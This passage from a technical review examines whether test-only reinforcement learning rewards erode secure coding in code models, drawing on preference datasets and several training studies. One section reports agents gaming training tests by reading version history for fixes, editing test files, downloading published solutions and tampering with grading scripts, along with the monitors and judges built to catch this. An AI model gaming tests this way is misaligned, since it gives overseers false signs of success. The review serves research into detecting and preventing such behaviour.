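Rajan gives such cases only as examples, so the audit doesn't measure what share of rewarded patches is vulnerable. Models alone judged which training patches were wrong. A second model reviewer, which did not see the first one's verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes in SWE-smith and marked 32 others as wrong. The audit also uses the reference fix as the standard of correctness. If that fix is itself vulnerable, a patch with the same flaw behaves identically and counts as correct, so the method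 would miss the kind of failure that SusVibes measures.

It is also unclear how much harm loose tests do in training. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites a GRPO experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed held-out scores by only 0.20 points.

### Defences against gaming the tests

Recent reports describe extensive measures to stop agents from passing tests dishonestly. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its developers added defences, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6 to 20.5 percent of cases. They edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4 percent and downloaded the published fix in 1.9 percent. The developers responded by collapsing the history into a single commit while the agent works, withholding the tests until grading, reverting any edits to test files, and blocking network access.

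Restricting the environment does not fully prevent cheating. The Qwen Team removed later commits from the history and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it, then reviewed the recorded runs of one of its models. The agent still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3 percent of runs, and those runs passed the tests 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for all runs. Runs in which the agent tampered with the grading scripts or tailored its code to the visible tests passed less often than the overall rate.

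The team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network requests, opened files and final patch. If a step matches a known trick, such as searching for the original pull request, the training system lowers the reward for the tokens involved. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks and adds them to the list.

The Qwen Team used three versions of SWE-bench to test the effect of training with a monitor that detects shortcuts. On average, the share of runs that passed the tests using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. However, the team used the same monitor for training and for classifying these runs, so a passing run that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean.

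Reflection combines several measures for Beam:

- The training system applies the agent's patch in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own machine can't affect the grading.
- Before training, an adversarial agent tries to get full marks on terminal tasks (work on a computer's command line) with wrong solutions, and Reflection drops every task on which it succeeds.
- During training, a judge model examines patches that pass the tests and looks for signs of cheating. If it finds any, it sets the correctness score to zero and keeps the length cost, so the agent gets the same reward as for a failed attempt of equal length.
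- Reflection also monitors the model's written reasoning for plans to cheat, but does not train against what it finds there.

These measures, as Reflection and the Qwen Team describe them, check whether the agent passed the tests without cheating, not whether its code is vulnerable. An agent that writes version A solves the task as stated without touching the tests or looking up the answer, so a judge with a rubric for reward hacking has no reason to flag it. The judge already reads every passing patch, so adding a question about vulnerabilities would be technically simple, though the answers might be unreliable.

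Reflection's length penalty may work slightly against security because it favors the shorter of two answers that both pass. Version B is no longer than version A, but checking a signature or validating an address takes extra code, and working out what an attacker might try takes extra reasoning. The pressure against any single check is probably weak, but it applies on every task, and a tests-only reward does not offset it.

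When the Qwen Team trains models to build web pages, it goes beyond tests and scores each page against a checklist with six categories: function, content, visual quality, layout, user experience and technical quality. Function makes up 37.7 percent of the items and technical quality 7.2 percent. Security is not a separate category, although web pages are an obvious place for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. A later version of the judge clicks buttons and fills in forms in a real browser, so it could in principle type an attack into a field, but its actions come from the task's requirements, which rarely mention attacks.

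Other recipes also combine several kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, reports separate reward curves for mathematics, code and instruction following, plus two for general quality. A security score could be added to such a mixture. Whether general quality scores or the preference stages of these recipes already reward secure code is a separate question.

The filters that make test rewards fairer may also remove security tests. Reflection discards a task if its tests require something that a solver could not work out from the task description and the visible project. The Qwen Team uses a judge model to check whether the tests match the instructions, and removes tasks that fail. These rules protect agents from arbitrary demands, such as a test that expects the original author's spelling mistake.

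The most useful security tests check things that the request leaves out. A filter that strictly required tests to match the instructions would reject many of the tasks in CWEval and LSCBench as unfair. Reflection's rule is less strict because its judges also look at the project's code and documentation. If every other query in the project passes its values as parameters, a judge could conclude that a test for SQL injection is justified. In a new project, or one whose code is already vulnerable, the judge would find no such context, so the task would have to state the security requirement to pass the filter.

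## Do preference data and user approval carry a security signal?

Besides test results, open recipes train models on judgments about which of two answers is better. A rater who reads both versions of the lookup function can see that version A pastes the name into the query, which an ordinary functional test misses. Preference data could therefore supply the missing security signal if raters look for vulnerabilities and recognize them.

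### How a preference changes the model

A preference pair consists of a request x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (for "win" and "lose"). Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer y to x a score r(x, y). Training pushes σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) towards 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that y_w is preferred. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a code recipe would otherwise use test results. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained such a model in *UltraFeedback* and used its scores with PPO.

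DPO skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For each pair it minimizes this loss:

```
L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )
```

π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before training. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since then, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller difference between the logarithms is then enough to bring the loss near zero.

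Suppose a rater prefers version B to version A. At the start both logarithms are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of B by 2 and lowers that of A by 3, then with β = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.47. If the rater had preferred A, training with the same formula would have made A more probable. The model learns about security from the pair only if one answer is safer than the other and the rater's choice reflects that. If both answers paste the name into the query, the model learns an unsafe form whichever one the rater prefers.

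### What raters look at

Cui and colleagues collected nearly 64,000 requests, 20,000 of them from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Four models answered each request, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on "instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, and helpfulness". Security is not one of these criteria, so GPT-4 could mark down a vulnerable program as unhelpful only if it noticed the flaw and thought it mattered to the user.

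*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) is a code-only dataset of 10,000 tasks with four answers each. It covers five qualities beyond functional correctness: instruction following, code explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. Each task is labeled with one quality, and GPT-3.5 rates the answers on it. The efficiency template includes the question "Does the code minimize computational time?" The style template mentions best practices and describes them in terms of readability, maintainability and efficiency.

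Of these sets, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most selective about its human raters. It has 40,476 pairs, of which 8,857 concern code in 14 programming languages. Only people with software engineering experience could rate the code. Three to five of them compared each pair, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. In addition to following the general guidelines, they had to assess whether the code has enough comments and follows established coding styles, neither of which concerns vulnerabilities.

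Cleaning the ratings may also remove what little security signal they carry. For each pair, Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most. Suppose four engineers find version A slightly better because of its clearer comments, while a fifth spots a SQL injection in A and rates B much better. The rule drops the fifth rating as an outlier, and A enters the data as the preferred answer. The rule makes sense for removing careless ratings, but it can't distinguish them from the rating of an expert who alone sees a flaw.

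*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the public vote on Chatbot Arena: they see two models' answers to the same request and "select the one they would use". Voters may consider security, but they aren't asked to.

| Source of preferences | Who judges | What they judge in code answers | Security as a named criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
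| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | No |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | One of five qualities per task, such as readability | No |
| HelpSteer3, code part | 3–5 people with software engineering experience | Overall preference, with added attention to comments and style | Not in the additions for code |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | Which answer they would use | No |

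### Do programmers notice insecure code?

Raters might reward secure code without being told to if they recognized it. The best-known evidence on this point is a Stanford study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which 47 participants, mostly students, had up to two hours to solve programming problems described to them as security-related. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. In the end, 33 had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web. Two raters classified every solution for correctness and security. The team dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague.

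The table shows the share of participants in each group whose solution the raters classified as fully secure, whether or not it also worked.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
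| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the study by Perry and colleagues, people with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the statistical support is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. In a regression pooled over all tasks, which controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). In the separate regressions for each task, the assistant had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

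The SQL result also contains an inconsistency. The text reports that 36 percent of the assistant group and 7 percent of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, a significant difference. In the study's breakdown of the answers, however, the control group's figure is 21 percent, or three people out of 14. With that figure, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The findings on confidence are more directly relevant to preference data. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assistant group, participants whose solutions were insecure trusted the assistant more to write secure code. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those whose solutions were secure.

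Perry and colleagues also counted how often people copied the assistant's output, a form of approval that a product could log. Copying was most common on the SQL task, where the assistant often built queries by concatenating strings. On that task, participants without security experience copied 25 percent of the outputs, compared with 7 percent for those with experience. They suggested that developers collect security-oriented feedback, since assistants such as ChatGPT already learn from pairwise comparisons.

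Other studies are mixed on whether assistants make code less secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) summarizes an experiment that Sandoval and colleagues published before the Stanford study, in which people who wrote C code with an assistant's suggestions produced only 10 percent more security bugs than a control group. It also reports a 2023 replication in which the share of an assistant's suggestions that were insecure fell from about 37 to 27 percent.

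The evidence that programmers fail to notice insecure code is more consistent. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) observed 44 professional developers, each working both with and without GitHub Copilot on tasks involving security libraries. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. Although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, only a few considered it when they used Copilot, and many did not realize that their final code was insecure. If such developers rated pairs for a preference set, their votes would seldom distinguish a secure program from a vulnerable one when both worked.

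### Raters and judges on matched pairs

Liu and colleagues tested this with CodePrefBench, a benchmark that includes 207 pairs of Python programs for the same task, one vulnerable and one secure. They took vulnerable programs that security analyzers had flagged, had GPT-4o repair each one, and ran the analyzers again to confirm the repair. They also removed comments from the code. Three developers from a team of 18 then compared the two programs in each pair.

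The developers judged 73.9 percent of the pairs to be equally secure. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 59.7 percent, counting each tie as half a point, which implies that the developers picked the secure program in about 23 percent of the pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3 percent. The developers nevertheless reported high or very high confidence in all their security ratings. The same team reached 84.9 percent accuracy on correctness.

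Large language models did far better when the prompt named security as the criterion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the secure program in 98.1 percent of pairs and Mistral Large 2 in 99.5 percent, but the small Gemma-2-9B did so in only 52.7 percent. The test is probably easy, since an analyzer can recognize every flaw, and picking the safer of two programs is simpler than deciding whether a single program is safe.

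The wording of the criterion also affects a judge's accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained their own judges on pairs of weaker and improved code, then varied the instructions. A judge built on Mistral-7B was right on 91.8 percent of the security pairs when the criterion named security, and on 73.9 percent when there was no criterion. A judge built on the larger Mistral Nemo fell from 95.2 to 82.6 percent. With a general criterion, the Mistral-7B judge did no worse on these pairs than with the security criterion, and the Nemo judge scored about three points lower. A rating prompt that lists only readability or efficiency might do worse than a general one, because it directs the judge to qualities other than security, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

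Comments can mislead judges too. When Liu and colleagues left comments in the code for both training and testing, the Mistral-7B judge's accuracy on security fell from 91.8 to 79.2 percent, though the Mistral Nemo judge's accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that appealing comments may make faulty code look better. HelpSteer3, by contrast, asks its code raters to check for sufficient comments.

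No published study appears to have run ordinary open reward models, such as those trained on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer3, on secure and vulnerable versions of the same program. Liu and colleagues' results without a criterion are the closest substitute, since a reward model normally sees only the request and the answer. But their judges were trained on pairs with explicit code-quality criteria, so these results may overstate what a general reward model would detect.

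### When the safer program is less pleasant to use

Approval can also work against security. Suppose a user asks for a web page that shows an invoice when someone opens its link. One answer looks up the invoice number in the address and displays the invoice. Another first requires a login and checks that the invoice belongs to the visitor. When the user tries both, the first shows the invoice, and the second redirects to a login page that the project doesn't have yet. Most people would probably vote for the first, even though it lets anyone read other customers' invoices by changing the number in the address.

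The same can happen whenever the safe version rejects an input the user expected to work, or adds a confirmation step. Efficiency criteria can also favor insecure code. In the Django task from SusVibes, the secure password function deliberately takes longer than the insecure one, so a judge that must reward the shortest running time has a reason to prefer the insecure function. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in code generation, where explicit usability requirements can lead models to neglect unstated security requirements.

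No one has measured how often raters reject a safe program because it is inconvenient. The developers in CodePrefBench rarely chose the vulnerable program, but they were judging security and had no need to use the software. The evidence that raters are indifferent to security is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are biased against it. Raters are also sometimes right to reject extra checks. A script that prints a greeting on the command line does not need to escape its text for a web page, and a model that adds such code everywhere is worse.

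### Preference pairs that do contain security

Developers can repair the signal by making pairs in which security is what separates the two answers. SafeCoder, an earlier project, collected vulnerable programs and their fixes from GitHub, but found only 465 usable examples in 145 million commits. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, generate the pairs instead, starting from a model that has already been through post-training:

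1. **Tasks.** For each combination of programming language and CWE weakness, a general-purpose model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) lists situations in which the weakness tends to arise. It then rewrites ordinary coding requests so that they involve such a situation. The prompt forbids it to name the weakness or ask for unsafe code. Xu and colleagues generate 10,000 requests per weakness, group similar ones together and keep the 2,000 most diverse, at a cost of about five dollars per weakness.
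2. **Vulnerable answers.** The model that they want to improve answers each request several times, and a static analyzer picks out the vulnerable programs.
3. **Fixed answers.** The same model receives its vulnerable program along with the analyzer's finding and repairs it. Xu and colleagues keep a repair if the analyzer no longer objects, and discard programs with syntax errors, near-duplicates and repairs that skip unchanged parts of the code. In the resulting pair, the fixed program is the preferred answer and the vulnerable one the rejected answer.
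4. **Ordinary pairs.** Each altered request came from an ordinary one. For the ordinary request, the model's normal answer is preferred and the fixed program from step 3 is rejected. These pairs discourage the model from adding protective code where it has no purpose.
5. **Training.** Xu and colleagues shuffle both kinds of pairs together and train on them with a relative of DPO.

The first step matters because ordinary training requests seldom lead to vulnerabilities. In a standard instruction set, about 0.7 percent of requests did, and the altered requests produced 25 times as much vulnerable code.

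In step 3, Xu and colleagues could have taken the preferred answer from the model's own unflagged programs instead of asking for a repair. They didn't, because an unflagged program may just avoid the dangerous operation. For example, a model asked for a program that lists the files in a directory may write one that runs a single fixed command. The analyzer doesn't flag it, since no user input reaches the command, but the program doesn't show how to pass user input safely.

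Xu and colleagues choose the ordinary pairs using a trial run, in which they train on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and save the model every 100 steps. They then look for ordinary answers that became less probable while the corresponding fixed programs became more probable, because they show which habits security training damages most. They keep the two most affected ordinary pairs for each security pair, then drop the least affected fifth of the whole selection.

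The training method, SimPO, uses the loss −log σ(β·a_w − β·a_l − γ). Here a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, and γ is a target margin between the two scaled averages. Unlike DPO, SimPO needs no frozen copy of the model, and averaging per token reduces the effect of answer length on the comparison.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 694 prompts from PurpleLlama, a Meta benchmark that also relies on static analysis. They measured ordinary coding skill separately. The last column shows the share of problems solved on one multilingual benchmark before and after training on ProSec's pairs.

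| Model | Vulnerable code, original model | With SafeCoder's pairs | With ProSec's pairs | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% | 32.4% → 34.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% | 24.9% → 29.0% |

The headline claim that ProSec makes models 25 to 35 percent more secure refers to the relative reduction in vulnerable code compared with SafeCoder's pairs. On three other models, the share of vulnerable code fell by 7 to 12.5 percentage points.

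The model needed the ordinary pairs to keep its ability to program. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, the share of vulnerable code on a smaller test fell to 5.9 percent, but the model's coding score also fell, from about 43 to 15 percent. With seven tenths, 25.6 percent of the code was vulnerable and the coding score rose to 45 percent. A model that has largely lost the ability to program also writes few vulnerabilities, just as version C of the lookup function leaks nothing.

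The result also depended on the training method. On the same smaller test, Phi-3-mini wrote vulnerable code 40.8 percent of the time before training, 34.7 percent after DPO and 25.4 percent after SimPO. Xu and colleagues tuned the settings extensively only for SimPO, so the comparison may be unfair to DPO.

The analyzer's findings can also be used without further training, by having the model revise its flagged code. When the original model could revise up to five times, 26.3 percent remained vulnerable, close to ProSec's 25.0 percent. With up to ten revisions, the share fell to 19.4 percent. This requires running the analyzer on every request, whereas ProSec's model writes the safer code on the first attempt.

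ProSec used a static analyzer to choose its training pairs, and the benchmark counted vulnerabilities in a similar way, so a model could score well by avoiding the patterns that analyzers flag while leaving other flaws in place. Xu and colleagues also measured security and function on different tasks, so their figures don't show how often a model's code is both secure and correct. None of the filters in step 3 runs functional tests, so a repair that removes the analyzer's warning but breaks the program could enter the training data as a preferred answer.

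## Does a tests-only reward make models write less secure code?

A reward that ignores security could leave the security of a model's code unchanged. Only passing the tests earns reward, so whether training makes the code less secure depends on how often secure and vulnerable programs pass. A simplified calculation shows how much a small difference in pass rates matters, and a few experiments on small models show what happens in practice.

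### How a difference in pass rates spreads a habit

Suppose a model solves some kind of task in one of two forms, a vulnerable one and a secure one. It writes the vulnerable form with probability p_v and the secure form with probability p_s, and the two forms earn average rewards r_v and r_s. If a program must pass every test to earn 1, a form's average reward is its pass rate. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward but limits how far the model moves at each step. We can imitate this by choosing new probabilities q_v and q_s that maximize

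```
q_v·r_v + q_s·r_s − [ q_v·log(q_v/p_v) + q_s·log(q_s/p_s) ]
```

The part in brackets is a penalty that grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The best choice multiplies each probability by e raised to that form's reward, then rescales both so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels out in the odds of vulnerable to secure code:

```
q_v / q_s = (p_v / p_s) × e^(r_v − r_s)
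```

How much each step changes the odds of the vulnerable form depends only on the difference in pass rates. Suppose the vulnerable form passes 80 percent of the time and the secure form 60 percent, and the model starts by writing each equally often. Each step multiplies the odds of the vulnerable form by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After ten steps the odds are e^2, or about 7.4 to 1, so 88 percent of the programs are vulnerable. If the pass rates were reversed, 12 percent would be vulnerable.

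| Pass rate, vulnerable form | Pass rate, secure form | Vulnerable share at start | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 2% |

In the first row, the overall pass rate rises from 70 to 78 percent over the first ten steps, while the share of programs that both work and are secure falls from 30 to 7 percent. A developer who watches only the functional score would see steady improvement.

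Real training is more complicated. The step size is not 1, but that only affects how fast the mix changes. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which makes small differences count for more. Pass rates also change as the model learns. If the model eventually writes both forms equally well, the reward stops favoring either one, but the model keeps whatever mix it had reached by then.

Either version A or version B of the lookup function could have the higher pass rate. Version A fails on the surname O'Reilly, so one test with that name would put version B ahead, and a tests-only reward would then teach the safe form. But version B can also fail. Python's sqlite3 module expects the values as a sequence, such as the one-item sequence `(name,)`. Without the comma, `(name)` is just a string, so sqlite3 treats each letter as a separate value and raises an error. A model that sometimes omits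 the comma would pass less often with the safe form than with the unsafe one.

Equal pass rates leave the odds unchanged in this calculation, but in the group of four answers to the lookup task, training slightly favored the more common form. If training adjusts each form's score in proportion to how often the model writes it, the log-odds of A to B change by (p_A − p_B)(r − r̄) per unit of step size, where r is the reward that both forms earn and r̄ is the average reward over all answers. With two copies of A, one of B and one failing answer, the change is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

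On many tasks, a model's programs don't differ in security, so a tests-only reward cannot favor less secure ones. In the pilot for *SecureCodeRL*, for example, the analyzer Bandit flagged none of the generated programs, so every model had the maximum security score of 1.0.

### A direct test on small models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this directly in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their method, REAL, combines functional tests with a static analyzer they wrote, which they call a detector. To see what each part contributes, they also trained models on the functional tests alone and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The functional reward is the fraction of tests a program passes, or −1 if the program doesn't run.

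Two of their datasets concern security. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, which Yao and colleagues made by having GPT-4.1 vary a set of hand-written programs. Each task asks for code that queries a database, so the solutions could be vulnerable to SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks and covers 17 weakness types, including command injection, missing authorization and server-side request forgery.

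The table compares each model before and after tests-only training. "Secure" means the detector found nothing. The last column shows the share of working programs that the detector flagged, calculated from the published rates.

| Test set and model | Working | Secure | Working and secure | Flagged among working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 20% → 2% | 51% → 97% |
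| SafeSQL, 3B | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 27% → 6% | 55% → 93% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 59% → 4% | 9% → 96% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 4% → 9% | 71% → 88% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 11% → 21% | 61% → 73% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 11% → 29% | 63% → 63% |

On SafeSQL, the 7B model wrote 75 secure programs out of 85 before tests-only training and 5 afterward, while the number of working programs rose from 55 to 74. The smaller models started with fewer secure programs and ended with about the same number as the 7B model, so within this range, using a larger model did not prevent the decline.

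On SecCodePLT+, training made the 7B model much better at writing working programs but hardly changed their security. The number of working programs rose from 49 to 128 out of 164, while the number of secure programs fell from 64 to 57, which could be chance. The detector flagged 63 percent of working programs as insecure both before and after training. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 11 to 29 percent because more programs worked.

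The smaller models' scores on SecCodePLT+ look worse than they are. The number of secure programs from the 0.5B model fell from 59 to 23, but 53 of the original 59 didn't work. An analyzer often finds nothing to flag in a broken program, such as version C of the lookup function. Training replaced most of these broken programs with working ones, and the number that were both working and secure rose from 6 to 14. However, the share of working programs that the detector flagged rose for both small models, though the 0.5B model had only 21 working programs at the start.

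Tests-only training raised the joint rate on SecCodePLT+ above the untrained model's at every model size. Yao and colleagues conclude that training on either reward alone makes the joint rate drop significantly, which is true in comparison with their combined reward.

A third dataset, APPS+, contains algorithmic problems, and its quality check looks for maintainability faults, such as missing type annotations, rather than security flaws. After tests-only training, the 7B model solved 67 percent of the problems, up from 59 percent, and the share of its programs that passed the quality check fell from 15.8 to 15.0 percent. Annotations rarely affect whether a Python program passes its tests, so the calculation above predicts roughly this result.

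### Why SafeSQL fell so far

At the start of training, the 7B model wrote secure queries on SafeSQL almost nine times out of ten. If secure and vulnerable queries had earned the same reward, it would have kept writing mostly secure ones, and the slight advantage of the more common form would have made them even more frequent. Its shift toward queries that the detector flags means that something in the training must have favored them.

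Yao and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but the penalty for programs that don't run is a plausible one. A forgotten comma in a parameterized query raises an error, and if that error counts as a failure to run, the program gets −1. Suppose the model makes this mistake in one program out of ten and otherwise passes every test. Its average reward for using parameterized queries is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If pasting the value into the query works every time, the unsafe form gets 1.0, the same 0.2 advantage as in the worked example. Unsafe queries can also fail, for example because of missing quotation marks, so this explanation needs a test.

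The difference in average reward could have been small. In the simplified calculation, the number of secure programs falls from 75 to 5 out of 85 once the differences at each step add up to about 4.8. That takes 24 steps at a difference of 0.2, or 240 steps at 0.02.

Secure queries could pass the tests nearly as often as unsafe ones. When Yao and colleagues trained the same 7B model with their combined reward, 73 of its 85 programs worked, compared with 74 after tests-only training, and the detector flagged none of them. With tests alone, the model probably settled on whichever form was easier to get right early in training, and the reward did nothing to change that later.

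Several things could explain why SecCodePLT+ turned out differently:

- Every SafeSQL task involves the same choice about how to build a query, so each update pushes on one habit. SecCodePLT+ spreads 655 training tasks over 17 weakness types, or about 39 per type, and a push on one type may do little to the others.
- The untrained 7B model had further to fall on SafeSQL, where the detector flagged only 9 percent of its working programs. On SecCodePLT+ it already flagged 63 percent.
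- Some SecCodePLT+ weaknesses overlap with the requested function. If a task asks for a program that lets only administrators delete records, an ordinary functional test may check that it refuses everyone else, and the tests would then reward that part of security.

Breaking the tests-only results down by weakness type would help decide between these explanations, but Yao and colleagues did not do this. If the first explanation is right, a recipe that trains on many kinds of task would harm security less than the SafeSQL results suggest, unless many of its tasks favor the same shortcut.

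### How far to trust the detector

The security figures in this experiment come from the team's own detector, which traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation without a safeguard. It is designed to catch more flaws, even if that means more false alarms. It identifies safeguards by conservative rules of thumb, so it may flag safe code that uses an unusual safeguard. For example, a cautious analyzer might flag a program that converts a price to a number before pasting it into a query, even though this code is hard to attack because a number cannot carry SQL commands.

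Some of the 71 working SafeSQL programs that the detector flagged after tests-only training may therefore be safe. But false alarms could explain the whole drop only if training had moved the model, on nearly every task, from safeguards the detector recognizes to ones it doesn't. This seems unlikely, since the reward gives no credit for safeguards. Both datasets come with security tests, and running them on the tests-only models would be a simple check. Yao and colleagues used those tests as an alternative training reward, but in the tests-only comparison they report only the detector's results.

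A detector is less reliable when a model is trained on its verdicts. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with several security rewards, including REAL's analyzer. The models improved on whichever reward they trained on, but those gains carried over unevenly to held-out tests of function and security. Models trained on the analyzer did worse on those tests than models trained on evidence from simulated attacks. This casts doubt on the size of the gains Yao and colleagues report for their combined reward. It matters less for the tests-only runs, because the detector's verdicts played no part in training those models.

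### Leaving out the security reward in other methods

Two other methods for training secure models each include a baseline that seems to show the effect of a reward that ignores security. These baselines are only indirect evidence about tests-only rewards, because neither used functional tests.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO on about 24,000 tasks designed to invite vulnerabilities. Their method, SecCoderX, rewards the model mainly when a vulnerability judge finds its code safe. They then repeated the training without the judge's reward. They averaged the results over two benchmarks, CWEval and Meta's CyberSecEval. The functional score gives partial credit for programs that partly work.

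| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Judged secure | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Trained without the judge's reward | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| Trained with the full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Training without the judge's reward did not make the model less secure, even though vulnerabilities were easy to introduce in the training tasks. Its security score stayed within a point of the untrained model's.

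The remaining reward explains why. To keep the model from deleting code, SecCoderX compares each new program with the one the untrained model wrote for the same task. A program earns 1 point for correct formatting and 1 point if its line count is no more than 30 percent below or 50 percent above the original's. Larger changes in length lose points, down to −2. Another term measures how similar the two programs' structures are, but the published formula includes it only multiplied by the judge's reward. If Wu and colleagues set that reward to zero, the structure term disappeared too.

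The model was then learning to format its answer and keep it about as long as before. Versions A and B of the lookup function have the same number of lines, so they would earn the same score, as would a broken program of similar length. Almost any reasonable answer gets full marks, so the reward provides little training signal. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher functional score to functionality becoming the only target, but their reward never measured whether a program worked. The result shows that reinforcement learning on security-related tasks does not damage security by itself, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a reward that distinguishes working programs from broken ones.

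Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, include a baseline that they call vanilla PPO. Their own method, SRCode, gives extra reward to the individual tokens that make code secure, and the baseline trains the same 7B Qwen model without those token-level rewards. Its results are mixed:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Untrained | Plain PPO |
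|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, C and C++ | Working and secure, by tests | 28.9% | 26.9% |
| CWEval, Python | Working and secure, by tests | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| CodeLMSec | No warning from CodeQL | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| CyberSecEval | No vulnerability detected | 61.9% | 65.8% |

The two-point drop in C and C++ is probably too small to support Quan and colleagues' suggestion that PPO without an explicit security objective neglects security. Nearly all the figures they report for that test are multiples of 1/52 after rounding, which suggests that the drop is a single task out of 52. On the two benchmarks that check only security, plain PPO did clearly better than the untrained model.

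It is also unclear what this baseline's reward measured. Quan and colleagues say its score came from a fine-tuned reward model. In the main text they call it training without explicit safety constraints, but in an appendix they attribute its good result on CodeLMSec to "instance-level security rewards", which would mean that the reward model did assess security. One of their examples fits the second description better. The task is to read an array position from text and return −1 if it is invalid. The plain PPO model checks the position carefully, but if it is invalid, the code prints an error and ends the whole program instead of returning −1. A reward from functional tests that included an invalid position would have penalized this. Either way, the baseline's reward did not come from functional tests.

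In the same work, Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then applied plain PPO. PPO lowered the joint rate on CWEval from 32.7 to 30.8 percent and the scores on CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval by two points each. These differences are also close to what chance could produce, but all three are declines. Further training may undo some of the security gains from an earlier stage, even when the reward doesn't penalize secure code.

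### What this means for large open recipes

The experiments show only that a tests-only reward can eliminate a secure coding habit in models of up to 7 billion parameters when every task involves that habit. On more varied tasks, the 7B model's working programs were as likely to be vulnerable after training as before. No published study appears to have compared the security of a model from a large open recipe before and after tests-only reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues compared six reward configurations, but all six included a security signal.

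A larger recipe could plausibly produce either result. One reason for concern is the number of training steps. In the simplified calculation, even a small, steady difference in pass rates dominates if training runs long enough, and Reflection's training run for Beam involved over 100 million attempts. Another is that repository tasks contain the kind of choice that SafeSQL tests.

On the other hand, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes when writing the safe form, which narrows the difference in pass rates. Its initial habits may also be harder to change. Contest problems, which make up most of the training for recipes such as DeepCoder, rarely offer both a secure and an insecure way to do the same thing. Contest habits, such as sizing a buffer for the largest input the problem allows, could still carry over to other code. The experiments above don't test this, because Yao and colleagues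 evaluated each skill on tasks like those in training.

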